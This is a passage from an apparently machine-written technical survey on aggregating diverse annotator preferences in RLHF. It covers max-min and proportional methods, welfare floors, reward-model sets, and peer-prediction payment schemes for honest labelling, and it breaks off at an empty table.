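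The paper also proves a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a single reward falls short of a group's ideal policy, and calls this an impossibility result. But when groups want different policies, any shared policy falls short of the ideal for at least one of them, including the policy MaxMin-RLHF produces. A more practical concern is that step 3 compares reward levels across separately fitted models, which requires setting a zero point for each model's rewards, and the algorithm's listed steps don't do this.

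Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their method, GRPO, is unrelated to DeepSeek's algorithm of the same name. The developer gives each group a weight and, after each label from a group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the group's loss. The weights scale the training updates, so groups whose preferences the model predicts badly have more influence.

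This protects groups whose preferences the model predicts badly, which aren't necessarily the groups that are worst off. A group that splits 60–40 on every pair has a loss of at least 0.67, while one that splits 95–5 can reach 0.20. The first group therefore keeps gaining weight even when the model has nothing left to learn about it. The method also includes the group's identity in the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group instead of finding a compromise.

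Ramesh and colleagues used Gemma-2B to test a variant on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing country compared with the same method without group weights. They treated each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so the test ignored minority views within countries. They also warn that training for the worst group can lower average performance, and that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

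### Training for the rest of the family

The policy that maximises the minimum also maximises some weighted average, which is why *MPO* (2025) describes max-min training as a generalisation of weighted rewards. In the example, the weights are 50% for each group, and A and B then both average 0.55. Using the minimum therefore has the same effect as raising the smaller group's weight from 40% to 50% and then choosing the right mixture.

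Xiong and Singh use reweighting for any p up to 1. The developer sets a target level of welfare and finds the nearest combination of utilities that reaches it. If the target is a minimum of 0.55, for example, a policy that always gives B produces (0.2, 0.9), and the nearest acceptable combination is (0.55, 0.9). The difference lies entirely in the smaller group's utility, so the next step puts all the weight there. Each step is an ordinary weighted-average problem. If every reward already has its own trained policy with the same reference policy and λ, the developer can solve it without retraining:

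π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂

If one policy gives A 90% of the time and the other gives it 10% of the time, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively produce a policy that gives it 39% of the time. In the version for several groups, everyone shares the same rewards for objectives such as helpfulness and safety, but each group has its own weights and its own p. Once someone has set a target for each group, the developer can look for a policy that meets every target, or minimise a combined measure of how far the groups fall short.

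Zhong and colleagues focus on estimating each group's reward. They assume the developer knows which group gave each label, and that the groups' rewards are combinations of r shared features out of d available ones. With M groups and n comparisons per group, fitting the rewards jointly reduces the squared error from order d/n to roughly d × r²/(M × n), provided r² is much smaller than both M and d. With three shared features, that condition requires far more than nine groups, so a developer with only a few groups gains little.

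They then choose the policy with the highest Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards still consistent with the data. This avoids choosing a policy because of optimistic guesses about responses that few people compared. The theory covers only deterministic policies, so in the example the method would select A rather than the 60–40 mixture.

### Learning the function from past decisions

A developer who can't settle on a value of p could infer one from earlier decisions. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Kanad Pardeshi, Itai Shapira and colleagues study how to do this when a policymaker has either scored combinations of utilities or chosen between pairs of them. They prove that the number of examples needed to learn a power mean grows only polynomially, even when the judgments are noisy.

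If the policymaker weights groups by size and chose A in the example, then p is below about 0.34. But a policymaker who maximises a weighted average and gives the smaller group more than half the weight would also choose A. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on decisions with other combinations of utilities. The method also copies the policymaker's judgment, including any bias, so its results are only as defensible as the past decisions.

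### Aggregating policies without comparable utilities

In *Policy Aggregation* (2024), Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia avoid comparing utilities between groups. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, and measure a group's satisfaction with a policy by the share of all possible policies, by volume, that the group likes less. Rescaling a group's utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change this share. The developer can then use a voting rule such as Borda's, or choose the policy whose lowest share across groups is highest.

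In the example, a policy that gives A with probability q is better for the smaller group than a fraction q of all policies, and better for the larger group than a fraction 1 − q. Maximizing the smaller of these two fractions gives q = 0.5, regardless of how large the groups are or how much they care.

However, the volumes depend on which responses are available. If the developer adds an exact copy of A, the smaller group's share becomes q², where q is now the total probability of A and its copy. The two shares are then equal at q = 0.71, which is 21 percentage points higher than without the copy. The method therefore removes the problem of scale but is still sensitive to copies.

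### Setting a floor for each person

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the average but add a minimum level of welfare for each person. For two responses, let φ(y) − φ(y′) be the difference in their features. The impact of a model is

ψ = average over pairs of (φ(y) − φ(y′)) × (probability of choosing y − ½)

If a person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θ, that person's welfare relative to random choice is θ · ψ. The achievable impacts ψ form a convex shape with flat sides, so maximising average welfare subject to a floor for each person is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The solution also maximises a weighted average of welfare, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor.

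A welfare floor of zero guarantees that no group is worse off than under random choice. On the rent-control prompt alone, only a 50–50 mixture meets this floor, because every gain for one group is a loss for the other. But welfare counts all prompts together, so a model can make both groups better off by favouring each group on the prompts that group cares about most. Setting the same floor for every group, as high as is achievable, maximises the minimum welfare across groups.

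The paper applies the framework to choices about kidney patients, recipients of donated food, trolley problems from the Moral Machine survey, and the chatbot responses in Community Alignment. The lottery in the table follows a randomly chosen person's preferences. The last column shows the correlation between two estimates of how much each person's inclusion helps or harms everyone else, one from each random half of their choices.

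| Data | Accuracy of individual preference models | Average welfare lost by the lottery | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 87.8% | 15.7% | 0.90 |
| Community Alignment | 74.5% | 26.0% | 0.39 |
| Donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% | 0.46 |
| Moral Machine | 60.1% | 41.8% | 0.08 |

The lottery reduced welfare least in the kidney and food data, where people agreed most. People there mostly differed over how much a feature mattered, whereas in the other two datasets they often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad. On Community Alignment, the floors removed the harm to the worst-off people, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute this drop to a small number of people at the floor.

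That finding depends on knowing individual preferences well. The correlation of 0.39 makes it doubtful that the method would identify the same people again. On Moral Machine, the individual preference models had an average log loss of 1.005 on held-out choices, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50–50. A floor based on such estimates could easily protect people from harms they wouldn't experience.

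### How groups and errors change the result

The 40% and 60% groups in the example divide people by what they want. If the developer instead groups them by age, and each age group contains the same 40–60 mix, every group values A at 0.54 and B at 0.62. The minimum and Nash welfare now favour B, although nobody's utilities have changed. The average favours B under either grouping. Clustering doesn't remove this dependence on grouping, because someone must still choose the number of clusters.

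The minimum also ignores group size. If one person in a thousand values A at 0.1 and B at 0.3, and the developer treats that person as a group, the minimum ranks B above A. Nash welfare still ranks A higher, but it would rank B higher if that person valued A at exactly zero, because any product that includes zero is zero. One alternative is to use rules that guarantee each group influence in proportion to its size.

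Estimation error creates a similar problem. Suppose 20 groups all have a true utility of 0.5, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.31 on average, so training for the worst-off group would favour whichever group's estimate was lowest by chance. Using the least favourable plausible rewards can make this worse, because a small group with few labels has a wide range of plausible rewards and can look badly off even when it is satisfied.

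A developer can test for these problems before training the policy. They can resample the annotators and repeat the calculation to see how often the worst-off group changes. They can also repeat it with other reasonable groupings, zero points and values of p to see which choices change the winner. If the worst-off group keeps changing, collecting more labels from the smallest groups is likely to help more than a better optimization algorithm.

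## Representing groups in proportion to their size

When a developer maximises the utility of the worst-off person, one person in a thousand can decide the result. A proportional rule instead makes a group's influence match its share of the population. Two of the five annotators should then get a share of about 40%, and the form of that share depends on how the system delivers its answers.

### A policy, a slate or a set of models

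Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three kinds of pluralism, which correspond roughly to three things a developer can make proportional:

- **Distributional pluralism:** one policy gives each answer as often as a reference population would. On rent control, it gives the balanced answer (A) 40% of the time and the one-sided answer (B) 60% of the time.
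- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer, either as a list or in one synthesis. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Every user sees a slate with both A and B.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. One way to provide this is a set of models, one giving A and another giving B.

Only the first is proportional by definition. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. When a slate can hold only a limited number of answers, a proportional rule determines how large a group must be to have its answer included.

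### Slates that represent every large group

Suppose a developer is choosing a slate of five answers, and 100 people each mark all the answers they approve of. Sixty people approve the same five one-sided answers, 20 approve only a balanced answer, and 20 approve only a refusal. If the developer picks the five most approved answers, the 60 people's choices fill the slate.

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes a condition called justified representation. Suppose 100 people are choosing a slate of five answers, which gives one place for every 20 people. The condition requires that if any 20 people all approve the same answer, at least one of them approves something on the slate. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because the condition covers every possible set of 20 people.

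The developer can always achieve this by picking the answer that the most people approve, setting aside everyone who approves it, and repeating with the people who remain. In this example, the procedure puts a one-sided answer, the balanced answer and the refusal on the slate, and any answers can fill the other two places.

The condition lets the 60 people end up with only one answer they approve. *Extended* justified representation requires more for larger groups. If 20 × m people all approve the same m answers, at least one of them must approve at least m answers on the slate. Proportional approval voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, meets this requirement. Each person who approves j answers on a slate adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to the slate's score, and the slate with the highest score wins. A slate of three one-sided answers, the balanced answer and the refusal scores 150. Replacing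 the refusal with a fourth one-sided answer lowers the score to 145, and a slate of five one-sided answers scores 137.

The extended condition makes sense for a parliament, where a larger party needs more votes. It makes less sense for a slate that someone will read, since three similar arguments for rent control are hardly more useful than one. The basic condition may be enough for such a slate.

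Even the extended condition protects only groups whose members approve the same answers. Consider these ballots:

| People | Answers they approve |
|---|---|
| 20 | x, y, p |
| 20 | y, z, q |
| 20 | z, x, r |
| 40 | s, t |

The slate p, q, r, s, t satisfies extended justified representation but is not in the core. A slate is in the core if no group of at least 20 × m people can name m answers that would give every member more approved answers than the slate does. Here, the first 60 people are entitled to three places, and if they used them for x, y and z, each would have two approved answers instead of one.

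*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that such a slate always exists, which had been an open question for years, and that one can be found in polynomial time. The Lean proof checker has verified the existence result.

The proof uses imaginary payments. Each person has a budget of 1, pays for approved answers on the slate, and keeps a reserve at least as large as any single payment. The slate is in the core if people can divide their budgets so that no answer on it receives more than 20 and the supporters of each answer left off together hold less than 20 in reserve. Suppose a group prefers m answers of its own because they would give every member at least one more approved answer than the slate does. Each member keeps paying for any of the m answers already on the slate and offers their full reserve for each new one they approve.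 Since every member gains an answer and a reserve is never smaller than the payment it replaces, each member offers at least 1 in total. But the m answers can receive less than 20 × m in total, so the group has fewer than 20 × m members and isn't entitled to m places.

The slate x, y, z, s, t passes this test. Everyone pays a third for each of their two answers and keeps a third. No answer receives more than 13.3, and the supporters of p together have only 6.7 left.

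A developer can choose a slate of five with an existing rule, proportional approval voting. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that this rule always gives a slate in the core when there are at most seven places. The rule is hard to compute in large elections, but a computer can easily score all 142,506 ways to choose five answers from 30. Developers can use the same rules for slates of written statements.

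### One policy that follows first choices

Random dictatorship picks an annotator at random and returns that annotator's favorite response, so each response's probability of being chosen equals the share of annotators who rank it first. Comparisons don't record these shares directly, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparisons still limit what the shares can be.

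Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival. The share who rank y first therefore can't exceed

u(y) = the smallest P(y ≻ z) over all rivals z

Among the five annotators, A's worst result is 40% (against B), B's is 60% and C's is 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so they must equal the true shares. The algorithm gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z), summed over all responses z

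Here that reproduces random dictatorship:

| Method, without a KL penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule, as in RLHF | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| NLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The match is not always exact. Suppose a third of people rank three responses a, b, c, a third rank them b, a, c, and a third rank them c, a, b. In another population, two-thirds rank them a, b, c and one-third rank them c, b, a. In both populations, two-thirds prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, so no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can distinguish them. The limits for a, b and c are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. In either population, each response gets at least three-quarters of its share of first choices, but the policy produces b a quarter of the time even in the second population,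 where nobody ranks it first.

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm satisfies four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers a to b, then a is at least as probable as b.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first, for some positive α that may depend on the population.
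- **Population-bounded manipulability:** there is a limit, which rises with a group's size, on the probability it can secure for its favourite by misreporting.

Without a KL penalty, neither RLHF nor NLHF satisfies the last two. In RLHF, the three annotators can make B the Borda winner by falsely ranking A below the refusal. Under the algorithm, the same lie raises C's limit to 40% and cuts B from 60% to 43%.

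For a group with population share w whose favourite is y, the limit on manipulation is u(y)/(u(y) + 1 − w), which never exceeds (1 + w)/2. The second limit is weak, since it would let a 10% group reach 55%. The first is much tighter when comparisons pin down the shares. For example, if u(y) is 20%, the same group can reach at most 18%. Neither limit makes the rule strategyproof.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, because always choosing a Condorcet winner gives no probability to other people's favourites. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that multiplies each u(y) by exp(κ × u(y)), where the developer chooses κ. At κ = 10, B's probability in the five-annotator example rises from 60% to 92%.

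One weakness of the algorithm is that adding a near-copy of one option can make the others less likely to be chosen. Suppose 40% of a large population prefers A and 60% prefers B. If a near-copy of B is added and the population splits evenly between the two versions, the comparisons allow for up to 50% of people ranking each version first, and A's chance of being chosen falls from 40% to 29%. The algorithm also treats compromises oddly. If 100 people have 100 different favourites and the same second choice, random dictatorship never chooses that second choice. The algorithm chooses it about half the time, because the comparisons can't rule out that up to 99% of people rank it first.

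Kim and colleagues' first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF beat a random choice of film 77.8% of the time and NLHF 77.1%, but both gave some groups' favourites no probability. The proportional policy won 59.9% of the time, and every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proportional share. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under the version with κ = 1.

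They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about favourite colours and on instructions with two simulated groups, one four times the size of the other. The last column gives the fraction of its proportional share that the worst-served group received.

| Test | Method | Win rate against the starting model | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional | 61.6% | 0.09 |
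| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | Proportional | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The lower win rates are expected because the measure rewards popular answers. The low values in the last column are more worrying. For simulated populations with 20 options, drawn in much the same way as the colour data, the exact rule guarantees 0.34 on average. The trained model reached only 0.09 with ten options, so training probably lost much of the proportionality. The difference on expertise is too small to mean much, especially since GPT-4.1 classified which group each answer suited.

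### A small set of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models so that the split among them matches the split among annotators. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score the first response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The paper measures the error as the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

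For the five annotators, the only mix of rankings that matches all three shares exactly is one reward model that ranks B, A, C with weight 0.6 and another that ranks A, C, B with weight 0.4. If the developer trains a policy on each and picks between them in proportion to their weights, users get B 60% of the time and A 40%. In the example with two indistinguishable populations, though, either population's rankings would form a calibrated set, and the two sets would produce different results. The annotators' real groups and their shares of first choices remain unknown.

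The set doesn't need one model per person. If the developer could copy k randomly drawn annotators, the expected squared error on a pair would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would bring it down to 0.01. In practice the developer can't observe anyone's full preferences, and even with every share known exactly, finding a perfect set is NP-hard. The training method is therefore a heuristic:

1. Fit a reward model to the vote shares instead of the majority labels.
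2. Subtract the set's current predictions from the true shares.
3. Fit another reward model to what is left, and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on held-out data stops falling.

Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four datasets, Halpern and colleagues found that two to four reward models had a lower error than any single one could achieve, and that gains tapered off at about six. Beating a single model is easier than it sounds, because a single model can only predict 0% or 100% on a pair and so is off by at least 40 points on a 60–40 split. Two equally weighted models that always disagree would predict 50% for every pair, which beats the best single model whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating the best single model on those datasets is weak evidence. The results on PersonalLLM (76%)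 and particularly Reddit summaries (84%) are stronger evidence, although PersonalLLM's preferences came from models rather than people.

They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without losing much calibration, but this guarantee is weak on contested data. In MultiPref, even the best reward model would disagree with a random annotator at least 37% of the time, and no model can disagree three times as often because that would exceed 100%.

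Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask for stricter guarantees when n rankings have to become k. Each condition sets a minimum for every whole number t up to k:

| If at least t × n/k people | At least t of the k rankings must | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank a response in their top m | Do the same | Yes |
| Share the same set of top responses, in any order | Have that set at the top | Yes |
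| Prefer a to b | Place a above b | No |

Pairwise calibration allows a small average error, so a small set can achieve it even when the exact pairwise condition in the last row may be impossible. All three conditions are compatible if preferences are single-peaked, as the five annotators' are. With three rankings, one must then be A, C, B. With two, both can be B, A, C, because the two annotators who prefer A make up less than half of the group.

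### Measures of pluralism

Each kind of pluralism needs its own test. For Overton pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues suggest listing the reasonable answers, for example by surveying people, and checking which ones a response covers. If there are four reasonable answers and a response covers three of them plus one unreasonable answer, its recall and precision are both 75%. For steerable pluralism, people or specialised reward models can judge whether a response fits the requested perspective. For distributional pluralism, the developer measures the distance between the model's answer frequencies and the population's.

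A good score on the last test can hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps these two percentages still matches the overall 50–50 split, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Overton pluralism has been measured the least. Of the 29 papers that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria for a clear objective and a real human reference, only four tested it, all against a whole population and none by country or subgroup. Researchers are nevertheless developing training methods for it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to cover several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined community-specific models with another model that summarised their answers.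 Counting the perspectives in a response is a poor substitute for a survey, because a model can easily produce views that nobody holds.

### Objections to proportionality

Proportionality is the wrong aim when a question has a correct answer. If 10% of annotators believe a false claim about a drug, a proportional policy repeats it to one user in ten. The problem is worse for dangerous requests, because a user can try again. If the policy complies 5% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

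Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the policy to reasonable answers, and Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics. This works for the examples of the drug and the dangerous request. It helps less with rent control, where annotators also disagree about whether to refuse. Whoever decides what counts as reasonable also has more power than any group the rule represents.

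Another objection is that a user who asks once sees only one response. If users have the same preferences as the five annotators, a policy that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% gives a user their favourite 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), while always giving B does so 60% of the time. The argument for the mixture is Diamond's point about fair chances, that the minority gets its favourite 40% of the time instead of never.

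A slate avoids the lottery but takes longer to read, and it can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Showing how many people support each answer would help. Letting users choose a model avoids both the lottery and the long answer but risks creating an echo chamber.

Small groups may still get no answer they approve of. With a slate of five, a group of 19 people out of 100 has no guarantee, and even if 20 people agree, the condition guarantees an approved answer to only one of them. A slate of 20 would lower the threshold to five people, but few users would read 20 answers. A sampled policy has no threshold, though a 1% group would see its preferred answer only 1% of the time. If a bad answer would seriously harm that group, a welfare floor or a veto protects it better than a proportional share.

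## Paying annotators so that honest labels pay best

Every aggregation rule needs labels that reflect what annotators think. But an annotator who earns a fixed amount per label makes more money by clicking quickly than by reading two long responses. Suppose annotators care about pay and effort but not about how the model behaves. Annotators who want to influence the model call for different safeguards. The developer has no answer key to check labels against, so an obvious fix is to pay a bonus whenever two annotators agree.

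### Why a bonus for agreement fails

Suppose annotators are paid for agreeing with each other on whether responses break a safety rule. One response in ten does, and a careful annotator judges correctly 80% of the time. Two careful annotators then agree on 68% of responses, but someone who marks everything "safe" without reading agrees with a careful colleague on 74%. Even an annotator who reads a response and thinks it breaks the rule does better by marking it "safe", because a careful colleague has a 62% chance of marking it "safe" too. If everyone marks everything "safe" without reading, they always agree. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, by Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, calls this the obvious best strategy when pay depends only on consistency.

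*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduces peer prediction, which treats each label as a forecast of a colleague's label. In the example, an annotator who sees a violation should expect a colleague to report one 38% of the time, compared with 22% for an annotator who sees none. The developer pays for the accuracy of the forecast that the label implies, using a formula whose expected score is highest when the forecast matches what the annotator really expects. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, an annotator who sees a violation earns 0.76 on average by reporting it and 0.73 by hiding it.

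Honest labelling is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the developer has to know the 10% and 80% figures in advance. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) also points out that annotators can earn more in an equilibrium where they all give the same label every time. In the example, annotators who all mark everything "safe" earn 0.95 each, while honest ones average 0.81.

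*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced a scoring method in which annotators give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% prefer the balanced answer on rent control and the typical prediction was 35%, that answer scores well even though it loses the vote. Prelec shows that honesty maximises the expected score even for people who think they are in the minority. However, Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the guarantee requires a very large number of annotators per question, and preference datasets rarely have more than five.

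### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own method needs only a few labels per question. Two annotators answer one question in common, and each also answers a question that the other doesn't see. The developer pays

(1 if they agree on the shared question) − (1 if their answers to the two separate questions match)

The second term estimates how often they would agree without looking at the same thing. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, each correct half the time, and careful annotators are right 80% of the time:

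| What the two annotators do | Agree on the shared question | Match on separate questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always give the same answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One is careful, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is careful, the other reverses every judgment | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every judgment | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

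More generally, if both are right with probability p and a share h of questions have the first answer, two careful annotators earn

2 × (2p − 1)² × h × (1 − h)

on average. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified formula omits the 2.) For the safety check, where h is 10%, this is only 0.065. If careful reading costs an annotator the equivalent of 10 cents per question, the developer must pay more than 56 cents per point when the answers split evenly and more than $1.54 when violations are rare.

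Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, even if annotators differ in ability and change strategy from question to question. If each question has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted annotator who is right more than half the time, careful, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium. The proof assumes that annotators don't know who their partner is and cannot collude.

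Individual payments are noisy. A careful annotator with a careful partner gains 1 point 34% of the time, loses 1 point 16% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. The guarantee concerns average scores, so it assumes that annotators value every extra point equally. This may not be true of someone who dislikes risk or who gets a bonus only above a certain score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) therefore look for a method in which honesty gives annotators the best chance of beating any given score. They find that no existing method naturally achieves this without strong assumptions, and they design one that does for questions with two possible answers.

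### Payments for comparing responses

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that questions are interchangeable before anyone reads them. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt are not, because learning that X beats Y changes what to expect when Y meets Z. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on this link. One annotator compares X with Y, a second compares Z with Y, and a third compares Z with X. The first annotator receives

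s₁ × s₂ − s₁ × s₃

where s₁ is +1 for choosing X over Y, s₂ is +1 for choosing Z over Y, s₃ is +1 for choosing Z over X, and each is −1 for the opposite choice. The payment is 2, 0 or −2. If X really is better than Y, then Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. An annotator who chose X should therefore expect to agree with the second annotator more often than with the third.

For example, suppose all six quality orders of the three responses are equally likely. Annotators correctly order neighbours in the true ranking 80% of the time, and the best and worst responses 90% of the time. An honest annotator agrees with the second annotator 60% of the time and with the third 40%, and earns 0.40 on average. An annotator who guesses earns 0 on average, and one who reverses every judgment loses 0.40.

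The method assumes strong stochastic transitivity: if a beats b more than half the time and b beats c more than half the time, a must beat c more often than a beats b or b beats c. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. Chen and colleagues also assume that it doesn't matter who judges a pair, so annotators can make different mistakes but can't belong to groups with different tastes. Under these assumptions, honesty is a strict equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. Each person needs to judge only one pair, although adding the linked comparisons can make a dataset up to six times larger. The model doesn't account for the effort that labeling takes.

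Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 249 people's existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. With their real rankings, over 75% of people would have earned money, and the rest would have earned nothing or lost money. If everyone had answered at random, about 50% would have earned money. The test favoured the rule because the researchers restricted the main sample to women aged 30 to 49 from similar regions who had spent over five minutes on the task. Nobody received these payments, so the test doesn't show whether the rule makes people more careful.

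### Hidden tests and repeated questions

Developers can instead mix in golden questions, which have known answers, and pay annotators a bonus for answering them correctly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need an undisputed answer and must look like ordinary ones. They pick candidates from the response pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On the tenth of pairs where the model was most confident, it matched the recorded preference over 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried.

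They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to pick the safer response in nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking ones, and half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular response, as in many surveys. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of golden question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
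|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, though with 45 people per version the difference could be due to chance. Every annotator could earn a bonus worth half the base pay, so the experiment tested how well the questions detected carelessness but didn't test whether the bonus improved anyone's work. With only two golden questions, someone who guesses passes a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to about a hundred.

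An annotator who knows the pass mark may work just hard enough to clear it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with the score. With n checked labels, the developer's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and like 1/n under steadily rising pay. Going from 25 checked labels to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4 under the bonus and 4 under rising pay.

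They also explain why checking against an expert works poorly for preferences. If people split 70–30 on a typical pair, a careful annotator agrees with a careful expert only 58% of the time, barely more than someone who guesses. On three of four datasets, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. Their alternative is to show the same annotator some pairs twice. The chance of getting the same label both times is

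½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully and δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ at 0.1, someone who is careful 95% of the time repeats 93% of labels, and someone who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. Telling these two apart with a 5% chance of error each way still takes about 220 repeated pairs, but it doesn't penalise anyone for unusual tastes.

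### How the payments go wrong

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover annotators who all follow the same irrelevant cue. Suppose two annotators always choose the longer response, which is listed first in half the questions. They agree on every shared question and match on half of the separate ones, so each earns 0.50, nearly three times the honest payment, without reading anything. Repeating questions doesn't catch this, because the annotators give the same answer each time. Golden questions can reward it if the reward model used to select them scores longer responses higher.

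Two annotators who copy their labels from the same AI model also earn 0.50. Copying can raise an annotator's pay even when everyone else is honest. If the model is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of other people's, a lone copier earns 0.24 instead of 0.18. Software that detects AI-written text can't detect this copying when the label is a single click.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer also collect AI labels and measure whether annotators still agree once those labels are taken into account. In the simplest version, the developer applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment only among questions to which the AI gave the same answer. Two annotators who copy the AI then match on both the shared and the separate questions, so they earn nothing. If the AI is right 80% of the time and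 its mistakes are independent of the annotators', careful annotators still earn about 0.12. A developer could treat length the same way, but can correct for a cue only if they suspect it or have labels from a similar AI model.

These payments can also penalise honesty when labels are votes rather than measurements. In the earlier rent-control case, where two annotators in five usually prefer balanced answers, an honest member of that minority loses an average of 0.06 per question under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, but would earn 0.06 by labelling according to the majority's taste.

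Chen and colleagues' rule can penalise annotators who honestly report the majority's preference. The five annotators' preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity, because the one-sided answer (B) beats the balanced one (A) but beats the refusal (C) less often than A does. In a large population with the same mix, someone who honestly chooses B over A loses 0.80 on average, because C beats B 40% of the time but never beats A. Choosing A would earn 0.80, so people have an incentive to report A, the Borda winner, as better, whatever they think. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that polarised preferences can make misreporting profitable.

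### Evidence from paid workers

There is little field evidence on how these payments change people's work, and none of the experiments described here tests whether they improve preference labels for language models. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared several social and financial incentives. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the social incentives had no measurable effect, while the Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreement did best. That supports financial incentives in general, but a penalty for disagreement makes it profitable to guess the popular answer.

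*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, a repeated game played in real time. Participants learned to coordinate, which is a risk for any project whose annotators can share tips.

Removing unreliable annotators after labeling can also change the aggregate result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such a filter is therefore part of the aggregation rule, as the sampling scheme is.

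### Choosing a scheme for a labelling project

| Method | What it requires | Effect on honest minority tastes | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
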